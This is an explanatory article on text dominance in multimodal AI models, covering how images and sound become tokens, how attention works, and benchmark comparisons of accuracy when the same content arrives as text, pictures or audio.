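# Text dominance in multimodal models: why written input is processed more reliably than images or sound

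## How multimodal models take in text, images and sound

Multimodal models are language models that accept at least one modality, or form of input, besides text, such as images, recordings or video. They tend to process written input more reliably than the same content in another modality, a tendency called text dominance. For example, a model may answer a question about a photographed chart incorrectly, then answer it correctly once someone types the chart's numbers into the question.

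Text dominance varies across models, and some favor another kind of input. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten omni-modal models (models that accept text, images or video, and audio together) a text, a picture and a sound that contradicted one another, and eight of the ten mostly followed the picture. A claim about text dominance should therefore specify the model, the date and the kind of test. Understanding it also requires some knowledge of how the models work, because the proposed explanations attribute the effect to different parts of the model.

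### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. A language model can therefore also take in a photograph if another component turns it into vectors of the right length, which can go into the same sequence as the vectors for the text.

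That component is usually an encoder, a separate neural network for images or for sound. *OmniScope* (2026), which treats the open model Qwen2.5-Omni as typical, lists four parts: a vision encoder, an audio encoder, a projector and the core language model, known as the backbone. An encoder's vectors generally have the wrong length for the backbone, and the backbone can't use their values directly, so the projector converts them with weights learned in training. The projector can be as simple as one matrix multiplication. Each resulting vector represents a patch of an image or a slice of sound and is called an image token or an audio token.

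Gemma 4, a family of open models that Google DeepMind describes in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), is one example. Its E4B version, meant for phones and laptops, has about 4.5 billion effective parameters (learned numbers). According to Google's *Vision understanding*, the software resizes an image and divides it into patches 16 pixels square. The vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and the model averages every three-by-three block of vectors into one, so each image token covers 48 by 48 pixels.

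The user can limit an image to 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens. At the default of 280, the picture shrinks to about 645,000 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026). That is a small fraction of what a phone camera captures, and small print can disappear in the shrinking, after which no later stage can recover it. Google DeepMind recommends the higher limits for documents and small text. In *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, lucianommartins, a contributor to the model's page, proposed making the maximum the default.

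Sound goes through its own encoder, which has 305 million parameters. The encoder takes in a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's energy at each pitch over time, and returns one vector for every 40 milliseconds. Video needs no third encoder because it is a series of still images, sometimes with a soundtrack. Gemma 4 uses 70 tokens for each frame, and Google DeepMind's 60-second video limit assumes one frame per second. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a related model that turns its input into vectors for tasks such as search. In that model's input, one-second segments of the soundtrack go between the frames, and a written timestamp comes before each frame and each segment.

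The table gives the resulting counts, with those of Google's hosted Gemini models beside them.

| Input | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the banana in this photo?" | about 10 tokens | about 10 |
| One image | 280 by default (70 to 1,120) | 258 if small; 258 per tile if larger |
| A minute of speech | 1,500 | 1,920 |
| A minute of video | 4,200, frames only | 15,780 |

The token count for the question is an estimate based on the rule of about four characters per token in Google's *Understand and count tokens*, which applies because Gemma 4 has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.5. The count for speech uses the rate of 25 tokens per second in Google's *Audio understanding*. Gemma 4 accepts at most 30 seconds of audio per clip, so a minute of speech needs two clips.

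A minute of speech at 150 words a minute becomes about 190 to 250 text tokens when transcribed, by Google's rule, but 1,500 audio tokens, so the backbone receives the same sentences spread over six to eight times as many vectors. The ratio depends on the model's design. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives one audio frame for every 160 milliseconds, or 375 a minute. Long videos skew the proportions further. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) reports that inputs on WorldSense, a benchmark of questions about videos with sound, average about 14,100 tokens, of which 90.9 percent are visual, 7.8 percent audio and 1.3 percent text.

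### Inside the backbone

Once all the input has been converted to vectors, the backbone processes them as one sequence. Each of its layers takes in one vector per token and outputs an updated vector per token, which the next layer takes as input. E4B has 42 layers. After the last one, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks an entry, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs again. The output is text even when nearly all of the input was an image.

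Attention is the step inside a layer in which information moves between tokens. For each token $i$ the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each token $j$ that it may draw on, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The attention that $i$ pays to $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The layer then adds the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to what token $i$ already carries. A layer does this many times in parallel with different learned weights, but the important property holds each time: the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one. Attention is a fixed amount, and every extra image or audio token competes for a share of it.

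In a backbone of this kind, a text token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. In E4B, five of every six layers narrow this further, to a window of 512 tokens. A full 30-second clip takes 750 tokens, so the end of the clip can draw directly on its beginning in only one layer out of six, where the whole input is connected.

A hidden state is the vector at one token's position after a given layer. It changes from layer to layer as attention brings in information from elsewhere in the sequence. Researchers often study the hidden state of the last token before the answer, because that token can draw on the entire input and the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position.

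A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the hidden states at one layer of a model, without changing the model. It computes $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, and $\hat{y}$ gives a probability for each possible label, such as each colour an object in a photo might have. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, the layer contains information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

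Yan and colleagues trained a probe for each layer of a model to predict which input the model's answer would follow. Probing every layer shows how deep in the network information becomes readable. However, a probe may recover an object's colour perfectly from a layer whose contents have no effect on the answer, so a good probe score is evidence that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

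### Cascades, attached encoders and joint training

Developers have three main ways to get a language model to answer questions about a recording or a picture, which differ in the input the model receives and the data it was trained on.

The simplest way to handle speech is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a text model answers from the transcript. The text model receives only text tokens, so it answers exactly as it would answer a typed question. The transcript leaves out tone of voice, who is speaking and background sounds such as a dog barking, and any words the recogniser gets wrong stay wrong.

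The second way is to attach an encoder to a text model that has already finished its main training. LLaVA, an influential open model from 2023, shows how little training on images this can take. Its developers first trained only the connecting layer, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, while keeping the weights of the encoder and the backbone frozen. They then trained the connecting layer and the backbone together on conversations about images, which GPT-4 had written from captions without seeing the images. Newer models still follow this general plan. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a pretrained text model that takes input from one encoder, most of which is shared between images and sound, and outputs only text.

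The third way is to train the backbone on several modalities from the start. For HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, for example, its developers first converted images and sound into discrete tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary much like words, and trained a single network on text, images and sound together. According to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), they only afterwards added encoders that produce continuous vectors.

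The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no image or sound encoders, so the backbone has to do all the perceptual processing. Each image patch is 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and one matrix turns these 6,912 numbers into a vector for the backbone. This replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with a 35-million-parameter component. For sound, the model projects the 640 raw measurements in each 40-millisecond slice in the same way.

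Many current models fall between the second and third descriptions. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, was pretrained on images and audio alongside web pages and code, but its encoders stayed frozen throughout. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* calls the whole family "natively multimodal", including both E4B and the encoder-free model. That label does not specify the share of text in the training data, which one of the main explanations of text dominance depends on.

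### Three measurements under one name

Researchers use "text dominance" for three quantities that need separate experiments and can move independently.

The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when content comes as text and its accuracy when the same content comes as an image or a sound. A model that answers 90 percent of typed questions correctly and 70 percent of the same questions in photographs has a gap of 20 percentage points. A substitution test can measure this gap by replacing the image or recording in an existing question with a written description and recording the change in accuracy. A matched-content test can also measure it by presenting the same question in several modalities, with each version containing the information needed to answer. The substitution test is easier to run but harder to interpret, because the writer of the description has already picked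 out what matters in the image or recording.

Text preference is how often a model follows the text when text and another input contradict each other. Researchers measure it with conflict tests, in which two or more inputs point to different answers. Yan and colleagues define a selection rate for each modality $m$, equal to $n_m / N$, where $N$ is the number of conflict questions and $n_m$ is the number on which the model picks the option that $m$ supports. With no preference, the rate is one half for two inputs and one third for three. A text rate of 40 percent is therefore a mild preference for text in a three-way test and a mild preference against it in a two-way test. Following the text is a mistake when the question asks what the photograph shows, but not when it asks what an example "is mainly about".

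Attention imbalance is the difference in average attention between text tokens and non-text tokens. Researchers can measure it from the model's internal computation without checking whether the model's answers are correct.

An invented example shows how far apart the three can lie. A photograph shows a banana that someone has painted blue, a caption reads "a green banana", and the question is what colour the banana in the photograph is. The caption has to be green. Bananas are usually yellow, and a model may answer "yellow" from its language prior, the answer that word statistics and general knowledge suggest whatever the picture shows. With a yellow caption nobody could tell that error from following the text. Suppose researchers run 100 scenes of this kind on two models:

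| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ("blue") from the photo alone | 97 | 60 |
| Correct from a written description alone | 99 | 99 |
| Accuracy gap | 2 points | 39 points |
| Photo plus green caption: blue / green / yellow | 11 / 88 / 1 | 55 / 10 / 35 |
| Text preference | 88% | 10% |

Model A has almost no accuracy gap. It identifies the colour from the photo nearly every time, but gives the caption's colour when there is a caption. Model B rarely follows the caption, but it has a large accuracy gap because it often answers yellow by default. A better vision encoder might help Model B but would do very little for Model A.

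Suppose that in both models the 280 image tokens together receive half of the attention, and about 20 text tokens from the question and caption receive the other half. Each text token then gets 2.5 percent and each image token about 0.18 percent, a ratio of 14 to 1. This imbalance is the same in both models, so it does not indicate which one answers with the colour stated in the caption.

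## Replacing images and recordings with written descriptions

By 2024, researchers were running substitution tests on omni-modal models, replacing images and recordings with written descriptions. When a model answers more accurately from the description, this suggests that it loses information between the original input and its answer.

### OmniBench

*OmniBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,142 multiple-choice questions, each about one image and one audio clip. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The clips last nine seconds on average, and 771 are speech, 265 are sound effects and 106 are music.

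The correct answer had to depend on both the image and the recording. Sixteen annotators wrote the questions and five inspectors checked them. The team then tested each question on LLaVA-1.6-34B, which accepts images but not sound. They gave the model the question with the image alone, with a transcript of the recording alone, and three times with neither. They kept a question only if the model refused to answer or answered incorrectly. Three quarters of the final questions passed without changes, and another 21 percent needed one or two revisions. The team discarded 121 others.

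Few models accepted text, images and audio together in 2024, so Li and colleagues prepared a written version of every input to include models that lacked one of the three. People transcribed the recordings, and InternVL-2-76B, an open vision-language model, captioned the images. Five models could take the test with the originals and with every combination of substitutes: three sizes of the open model UnifiedIO2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Reka-core from the company Reka. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

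| Model | Image + recording | Image only | Recording only | Image + transcript | Caption + recording | Caption + transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedIO2-large | 27.06 | 29.07 | 29.07 | 34.33 | 29.16 | 30.74 |
| UnifiedIO2-xlarge | 38.00 | 34.76 | 31.17 | 43.17 | 32.22 | 33.80 |
| UnifiedIO2-xxlarge | 33.98 | 33.45 | 32.49 | 40.81 | 32.05 | 34.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.91 | 26.09 | 27.93 | 44.40 | 38.62 | 42.03 |
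| Reka-core | 30.39 | 30.65 | 23.12 | 46.58 | 29.42 | 42.23 |

All five models improve when a transcript replaces the recording, and four of the five get worse when a caption replaces the image. For the three UnifiedIO2 models, the transcript raises accuracy by 7.27, 5.17 and 6.83 points, an average of 6.42. The caption changes accuracy by +2.10, −5.78 and −1.93 points, an average loss of 1.87. With both inputs as text, the changes are +3.68, −4.20 and +0.17 points, which nearly cancel to an average loss of 0.12.

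Li and colleagues ran a paired t-test on the transcript gain across the three UnifiedIO2 models and got a p-value of 0.047, but they mistakenly used the models' accuracy on the speech questions as the baseline. With the baseline for all questions, the same test gives about 0.01, so the gain is more consistent than they reported. However, the test covers only three sizes of one model, and the other two models in the table look quite different from UnifiedIO2 and from each other.

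Reka-core gains 16 points from transcripts. It scores about the same with the recording (30.39 percent) as without it (30.65 percent), so it was getting no benefit from the audio. Gemini 1.5 Pro gains only 1.5 points from transcripts, about one standard error on a test of this size. It loses 15 points without the image and 17 without the recording, so it uses both.

These differences are easier to compare as a ratio. Let $A_0$ be a model's accuracy without the recording, $A_r$ its accuracy with the recording and $A_t$ its accuracy with the transcript. Then

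$$r = \frac{A_r - A_0}{A_t - A_0}$$

is the share of the transcript's benefit that the model gets from the recording itself. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, $r$ is 16.82 / 18.31, or 92 percent. For UnifiedIO2-xlarge it is 39 percent and for UnifiedIO2-xxlarge 7 percent. Reka-core and UnifiedIO2-large do better with no recording at all, so their ratios are negative: about −2 percent and −38 percent. A single "text helps by so many points" figure for these five models would describe none of them.

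Models that received no audio scored higher than any of the five. Given the image and the transcript, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4 percent and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 57.6. Given only the caption and the transcript, GPT-4o scored 60.5. Three people who took the test with the original images and recordings averaged 63.2 percent, which is not a statistically significant difference from GPT-4o's score. In 2024, the best way for a model to answer a question about an image and a sound was often to have another system transcribe the sound first.

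### What a gain from text can mean

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why transcripts helped the UnifiedIO2 models and captions did not: the models handle audio poorly, and the captions contain noise that the transcripts don't. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because people wrote all the transcripts and a model wrote all the captions. Better captions might have improved results on images too.

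A more general objection to substitution tests is that whoever writes the description has already perceived the input and selected what to include. Suppose a model is given a photo of a crowded kitchen, a recording of a high whistle, and a question about what the cook should do next. If the recording is replaced with the words "a kettle whistles", the writer has already identified the sound, which may have been the only hard part. This is less of a concern for speech because the transcript contains the same words as the recording, although the writer has still separated those words from the background noise.

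A little algebra shows how much a gain leaves open. Let $p$ be the chance that the model picks up the fact a question depends on from the original input, and $u$ the chance that it answers correctly once it has that fact. Let $s$ be the chance that the description contains the fact, and $v$ the chance that the model then answers correctly from the description. Ignoring lucky guesses, the gain is

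$$G = sv - pu.$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.95 and $v$ is 0.9, so that descriptions yield 85.5 percent accuracy. One model picks up the fact from the original image or recording 60 percent of the time and, when it does, uses it correctly 90 percent of the time. For another model, these two rates are swapped. Both score 54 percent with the originals and gain 31.5 points from descriptions, but a better encoder would help the first model a great deal and the second very little.

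The description can also act as a hint. If its writer knows the question, or has a good sense of what people ask about, the description will mention the kettle and leave out the other forty objects in the kitchen. That raises $v$ above $u$ even for a model with no particular weakness in images or sound, because a short list of relevant facts is easier to process than a full scene.

The answering model can write the description itself, which avoids relying on an outside writer. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with seven omni-modal models. They kept the original input alongside the description and raised accuracy by 7.29 percent on average. Another way to avoid an outside writer is to drop descriptions and pose the same task in different modality combinations, as the matched-content test *XModBench* (2025) does.

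OmniBench has flaws that make small score differences hard to interpret. The filter meant to ensure that each question needs both inputs relied on LLaVA, so it could miss questions that a stronger model can answer from one. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o correctly answered 45.7 percent of the questions from the transcript with no picture, and 42.2 percent from the picture with no sound, both far above chance. When GPT-4o can answer from the transcript alone, it makes little difference whether the picture arrives as pixels or as a caption. Many of the answer keys are also wrong. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UNO-Bench*, checked a random sample and judged 75 percent of the answers correct. Wrong keys affect every column of the table in the same way, so they distort the absolute scores more than the comparisons, but they still shrink the differences between columns.

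### MCBench, where the text came first

The hint problem is easy to see in *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) because its descriptions existed before its images and sounds. The benchmark has 1,196 short scenarios in which a model must judge whether a situation is safe. Nearly all come in safe and unsafe pairs that differ in only one or two details. Each scenario has an image, an audio clip and a line of dialogue in text.

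To make the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rules of the form "if this and this, then unsafe". It then used each rule to write descriptions of one image and one sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the image, and Stable Audio generated the sound. People removed scenarios in which the image or sound didn't match its description.

With the generated images and sounds, the models do only moderately better than the 50 percent that guessing would score. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 64.4 percent, Qwen2.5-Omni 64.5 percent in its 3-billion-parameter version and 55.2 percent in its 7-billion-parameter version, and InternOmni 62.7 percent. Luong and colleagues then swapped the original descriptions back in:

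- Replacing the image with its description improved every omni-modal model they tested.
- Replacing the sound with its description helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Qwen model modestly, and hurt InternOmni and the smaller Qwen model.
- Replacing both produced large gains for all of these models except the smaller Qwen, which barely moved.

This reverses half of the OmniBench result, since here replacing images with descriptions helps more reliably than replacing sounds does. At least part of the difference comes from how the team made the inputs. Gemini generated the images from the descriptions, so any details it drew badly are still intact in the text.

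The sound descriptions contain information that a recording could not. One describes a pill bottle opening and then someone writing a farewell note. In a recording, the writing would be the sound of a pen scratching on paper, which does not indicate what kind of note it is. The instructions for producing the audio clips also excluded background sounds and voices, such as an office murmur or a whisper, even where the description mentioned them. A model may therefore answer better from the text because it received more information.

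One experiment in the same study helps to separate selection from perception by giving models the true conditions of each scenario in words, with no image or sound. Accuracy on the unsafe scenarios rose from 70.7 to 99.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 56.4 to 98.3 for the smaller Qwen model and from 42.6 to 98.6 for the larger one. On the safe scenarios it fell by 16.8, 46 and 37.2 points respectively. The two kinds of scenario are about equally common, so overall accuracy changed by roughly +6, −2 and +9 points. Most of the apparent improvement in perception was a shift toward answering "unsafe". In one safe scenario the conditions were driving, a text notification and a voice command, and all three models called it unsafe, mostly because of the notification.

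In the second experiment, models received the original image and sound plus both rules from the pair, one safe and one unsafe, and had to decide which rule the scene satisfied. The rules identify the details that matter, as a written description would, but the model still has to look and listen for them. Accuracy rose from 64.5 to 71.2 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 55.2 to 65.1 percent for the larger one, though these gains are approximate because the scoring differs slightly between the two conditions. Even with the relevant details identified, the models got about three in ten scenarios wrong, which is hard to explain except by weak perception or weak use of what they perceived.

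### Newer models

The swap experiments in MCBench did not include any omni-modal model released in 2026. The best starting point for seeing how the effect has changed is the substitution test that Chen and colleagues ran in 2025. Their benchmark has 1,250 questions about photos or videos combined with sound, and 98 percent of them need both inputs. People wrote the questions, mostly using private material, and human speakers recorded all the dialogue. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the captions, and people wrote most of the text that replaced the sound. The table shows percent accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

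| Model | Original picture and sound | Caption replaces picture | Text replaces sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.3 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.9 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 42.1 | 42.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 32.6 | 27.3 | 34.3 |

Qwen2.5-Omni still shows the OmniBench pattern, in which replacing sound with text helps and replacing pictures with text hurts. Its successor, Qwen3-Omni, shows neither effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about six points lower whichever input is replaced with text. It scores 33.7 percent without sound. The recordings add 37.2 points to that score and their written versions add 31.0, so the ratio $r$ from the previous table is 120 percent. Four other open models in the test score between 27.8 and 29.7 percent with the originals, which is too close to guessing for their small differences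 to mean much.

The captions don't fully explain these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them itself, so its 5.8-point loss shows that even a strong model's own description of a scene leaves out details it can use when given the scene directly. Chen and colleagues also limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning before each answer and turned reasoning off for the two Flash models. With more room to reason, the models might write out more of what they perceive before answering, which could change the comparison.

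The cleanest comparison for models of late 2026 is between speech and its transcripts. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), by researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba, tested six models on 354 conversations in ten languages, once as transcripts and once as audio. The transcripts keep every hesitation and self-correction, and the researchers removed conversations that depend on background sounds, so the text contains everything a model needs. All six models scored lower on audio, by amounts ranging from 0.7 points for Qwen3.8 Omni to 31.6 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8.6 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 6.9. Muse Spark had the highest score of the six on transcripts (64.0 percent) and the lowest on audio (32.4 percent).

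In nine of the ten languages the audio is synthetic speech made from the transcripts, so flaws in the synthesis could cause part of a loss. The English recordings are of real people, and the largest and smallest losses there are about the same, at 24.9 points for Muse Spark and none for Qwen3.8 Omni. The 2024 finding that transcripts give better results than recordings therefore still holds for several leading models, by very different margins, and no longer holds for at least one.

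In *SleuthVLM*, Wu, Gou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 muted videos, a transcript with a timestamp for every word, and tools for searching the transcript and zooming in on frames. Across four benchmarks of questions about videos with sound, this system averaged 75.0 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which receives the actual audio.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the searching. On LVOmniBench, whose videos run from 10 to 90 minutes, Gemini scored 70.7 percent in one pass. When Wu and colleagues put Gemini into the same search system, with an extra tool for playing short stretches of audio, it scored 74.4 percent. Opus, which had transcripts but no access to the sound, scored 75.5 percent, or 11 more correct answers out of 1,014 questions. Opus and Gemini are also different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text.

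The system relies heavily on the transcript. When Wu and colleagues removed it from a version that runs on the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy fell by 17.4 points on short videos and by 16.6 on long ones, even though the model compensated on the long videos by taking more steps and viewing more frames. Accuracy on questions about non-speech sounds also fell, by 10.5 points, because the system uses the transcript to work out when things happen and therefore where to look.

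### What a description leaves out

In all of these tests, text has the largest advantage when the answer lies in spoken words. Transcripts do well on LVOmniBench partly because about 75 percent of its questions depend on speech. The advantage is smaller when the answer depends on how something sounded or where things were.

Tone of voice is the clearest example of what a written version can lose. On the speech questions in UNO-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 72.2 percent with the recordings and 66.0 percent with transcripts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to tone, emotion and rhythm, which a transcript drops. That is plausible, but their test doesn't isolate these factors. The speakers used several kinds of Chinese, including Sichuan dialect, and a standard transcript can lose dialect as well as emotion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores almost the same with both (55.2 and 55.1 percent),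 so hearing the voice gave it almost no advantage over reading the transcript.

Emotion recognition gives a more direct measurement. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) examines when speech models behave like a cascade, using erasure, a technique that removes one kind of information from a model's internal representations and measures how much performance drops. Erasing acoustic information lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by 18 percent on MELD, a set of dialogue clips with emotion labels. Erasing text information brought the scores of both models tested close to zero. Qwen2-Audio evidently uses the sound of a voice to judge emotion, but it depends on the words far more. The paper recommends tests in which the correct label depends on the delivery, such as a sincere and a sarcastic reading of the same sentence. Both readings would have the same transcript, so a model given only the transcript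 could do no better than chance.

The loss of voice information during transcription can also be measured. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, trained simple probes to recover properties of the voice from the internal states of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. The probe for the speaker's identity scored 38.8. They then retrained Whisper so that the original sound could be reconstructed from the transcript and these states together, and the same probe scored 79.3. Probe scores also rose from 27.5 to 46.8 for pitch and from 14.6 to 30.8 for loudness, while transcription errors on a standard test fell from 4.4 to 2.0 percent. Ordinary training for transcription had done little to make Whisper keep this information.

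Cui and colleagues' speech model receives the transcript as ordinary text, plus a single vector summarising how the person spoke. This suits a backbone trained on text, which handles words best as text, and the vector adds information that the words can't carry.

Music is harder to put into words than speech is. In the SleuthVLM experiments on LVOmniBench, the system with the smaller Qwen model and a transcript correctly answered 63 percent of the questions about speech, 53 percent of those about music and 52 percent of those about other sounds. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) also reports lower accuracy for music than for speech, in a cascade that uses full audio captions instead of transcripts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro answering from captions, accuracy on the MMAR benchmark was 82.0 percent for speech, 64.9 percent for other sounds and 49.0 percent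 for music.

These figures compare different questions, and music questions may be harder even for a model with the original audio. A better test keeps the questions fixed and improves the description. Wu and colleagues did that by giving the Qwen system a tool that captions any stretch of audio, and its accuracy on the music questions in WorldSense rose by 10.9 points. On OmniVideoBench, the gain was only 2.2 points.

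In one example, the transcript of a music clip contains a single word, and the question is about how the music changes. The caption tool described a fast opening that turns slow and gentle at about eight seconds, which was enough to answer. A second tool computes measurements from the sound, such as its frequencies over time. It raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on the WorldSense music questions by 3.2 points. It also provided the answer to a question about a tuning interval, which few people would think to describe in a caption.

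UNO-Bench groups music with other non-speech sounds, in a set of 156 questions judging by the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers 64.1 percent of them correctly with the sound and 57.7 percent with a written description instead, a difference of ten questions. Several small open models do better with the description. Ming-lite-Omni-1.5, for example, scores 35.3 percent with the sound and 43.6 percent with the description. The description leaves out the same information for both models, but Ming's audio processing loses more than the description does.

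Captioning very long recordings can be worthwhile despite the lost detail. *VoiceGiraffe* (2026) compares captions with the original audio for recordings about an hour long. Captions of successive clips lose speaker traits, rhythm of speech, background events and the transitions between them. They also shrink an hour of sound to a length that models with short audio windows can handle, and these models gain the most from captions. Models that can take in the whole recording do better with the original audio when the question depends on acoustic detail.

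There is less evidence on spatial layout. A picture with 12 objects contains 66 pairs, each with its own relation of left or right, near or far, in front or behind. A caption of ordinary length states only a few of these relations, and a writer who doesn't know the question has to guess which ones to include. UNO-Bench tests spatial reasoning, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest skill there, at 45.0 percent against 70.9 overall, but Chen and colleagues do not give a separate score for spatial questions with captions. They split the caption results only into perception and reasoning, where captions lowered the model's score by 8.2 and 4.4 points. Both groups include some spatial questions, so the loss on layout could be larger or smaller than either figure.

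## The same question as text, picture and sound

A matched-content test can isolate the form of the input better than a substitution test, because it can do without a written description. The easiest material to use already exists in two standard notations. A chess position, for example, can be a picture of a board or a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which uses letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. A program can draw the board from the text, so nobody has to choose which details of the picture to describe.

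With an exact conversion, both versions contain the fact that a question depends on, and neither contains a hint. Ignoring lucky guesses, the accuracy gap is then

$$G = p_t u_t - p_i u_i$$

where $p_t$ and $p_i$ are the chances that the model reads the fact correctly from the text and from the image, and $u_t$ and $u_i$ are the chances that it then answers correctly. The test still cannot tell whether a gap comes from reading or from use.

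### Two notations for one thing

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,200 four-option questions in four fields that have both a written and a visual notation. In chemistry, the text is a SMILES string, which represents a molecule's atoms and bonds as a row of characters. In music, it is ABC notation, which writes a tune in letters. Graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges, appear as a drawing or as an adjacency matrix, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which nodes connect. Standard software did the conversions.

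The team tested 21 models and told each to reason step by step. The table shows percent accuracy for three of them, with the text score first and the picture score second.

| Field | Text and picture | GPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | FEN; board | 71.0 / 74.6 | 80.6 / 71.8 | 29.5 / 38.9 |
| Chemistry | SMILES; structural diagram | 91.0 / 75.8 | 94.5 / 85.1 | 29.6 / 44.3 |
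| Music | ABC; sheet music | 80.6 / 34.3 | 58.1 / 34.8 | 28.2 / 26.0 |
| Graphs | matrix; drawing | 79.1 / 68.4 | 97.4 / 39.4 | 34.0 / 30.7 |
| All | | 80.4 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 57.8 | 30.3 / 35.0 |

Eighteen of the 21 models scored higher on text. The exceptions were three small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama 3.2 11B (28.9 percent on text, 33.0 on images) and InternVL2.5-8B (32.4 and 33.7). Guessing gives 25 percent and none of the three scored above 35, so their results show little except that the form of the input can't matter much until a model can do the task.

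The gap varies widely between fields. Sheet music alone accounts for two thirds of GPT-5's gap. Claude 4.1 Opus loses most on drawings of graphs, where it answers 39.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 97.4 percent from the matrix. In chess, 13 of the 21 models did better with the picture of the board. A model's average gap therefore depends heavily on which four fields Tang and colleagues chose for the benchmark.

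They also counted how often a model gave the same answer to both versions of a question. Two unrelated solvers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ would agree by luck on a share

$$R = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{3}$$

of four-option questions. The first term covers the cases in which both are right, and the second covers those in which both pick the same wrong option. For GPT-5, $R$ is 53.2 percent, and the model's two answers matched on 62.7 percent of questions. They could not have matched on more than 82.8 percent, because the two accuracies differ by 17.2 points, so GPT-5 gets about a third of the way from luck to the maximum. Claude 4.1 Opus agrees with itself on 57.5 percent of questions, where luck would give 50.2, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 34.7 percent, where luck would give 25.7.

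Even these small excesses may not show that the two forms share any processing, because some questions are easier than others and a model would tend to get those right in both forms.

The test also gave models the matrix and the drawing together. With both, GPT-5 answered 99.9 percent of the graph questions correctly, which suggests that its mistakes with each form alone were on different questions. Claude 4.1 Opus did no better overall with both forms (81.4 percent) than with text alone (82.7 percent).

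Written notation can be hard for models to read too, because tokenizers split it without regard to its meaning. In FEN, two adjacent white pawns are written "PP", which a tokenizer may merge into a single token. SMILES strings break into pieces such as "OC" and "([", which cut across atoms and brackets. ABC notation has plenty of punctuation to split at, and an adjacency matrix is all commas, zeros and ones, so both split cleanly. Text also has its clearest advantage in music and graphs. Tang and colleagues conclude that bad splitting lowers accuracy on the written form in chess and chemistry.

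Their direct test does not support this. When they reran the chess tasks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B with one token per piece, accuracy went from 54.2 to 54.0 percent. They suggest that cleaner splitting helped but was offset by unfamiliarity, since the model had learned chess from strings in which "PP" was one token. That is possible, but the result is equally consistent with splitting having no effect.

With images, they found severe errors when the borders between patches fell near a point where two edges of a graph cross. The models then made up connections among nearby nodes.

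### Questions as pictures of text

Another way to match content is to print the question and show the model a picture of it. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,500 questions from four existing benchmarks. A thousand of these also come with a photo or diagram, which is the same in the text and picture versions. A model and human reviewers checked the pictured questions against the original wording.

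Across more than 30 models, the drop in accuracy when questions were shown as pictures instead of typed text ranged from 0.3 points for MiMo-VL-7B-RL (61.9 to 61.6 percent) to 31.0 points for NEO-9B-SFT (59.5 to 28.5 percent). MiMo's drop amounts to four or five questions. NEO's score on pictures is barely above the 26 percent expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which make up nearly all of the test, so the model evidently could not read most of the pictures.

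Model size does not predict the loss. InternVL3.5 lost 13.7 points with 241 billion parameters and 9.1 with 8 billion. Across 18 representative models, the loss averaged 15.2 points on questions without a photo or diagram and 10.5 on questions with one. A photo or diagram gives the model other information to use when it misreads a word.

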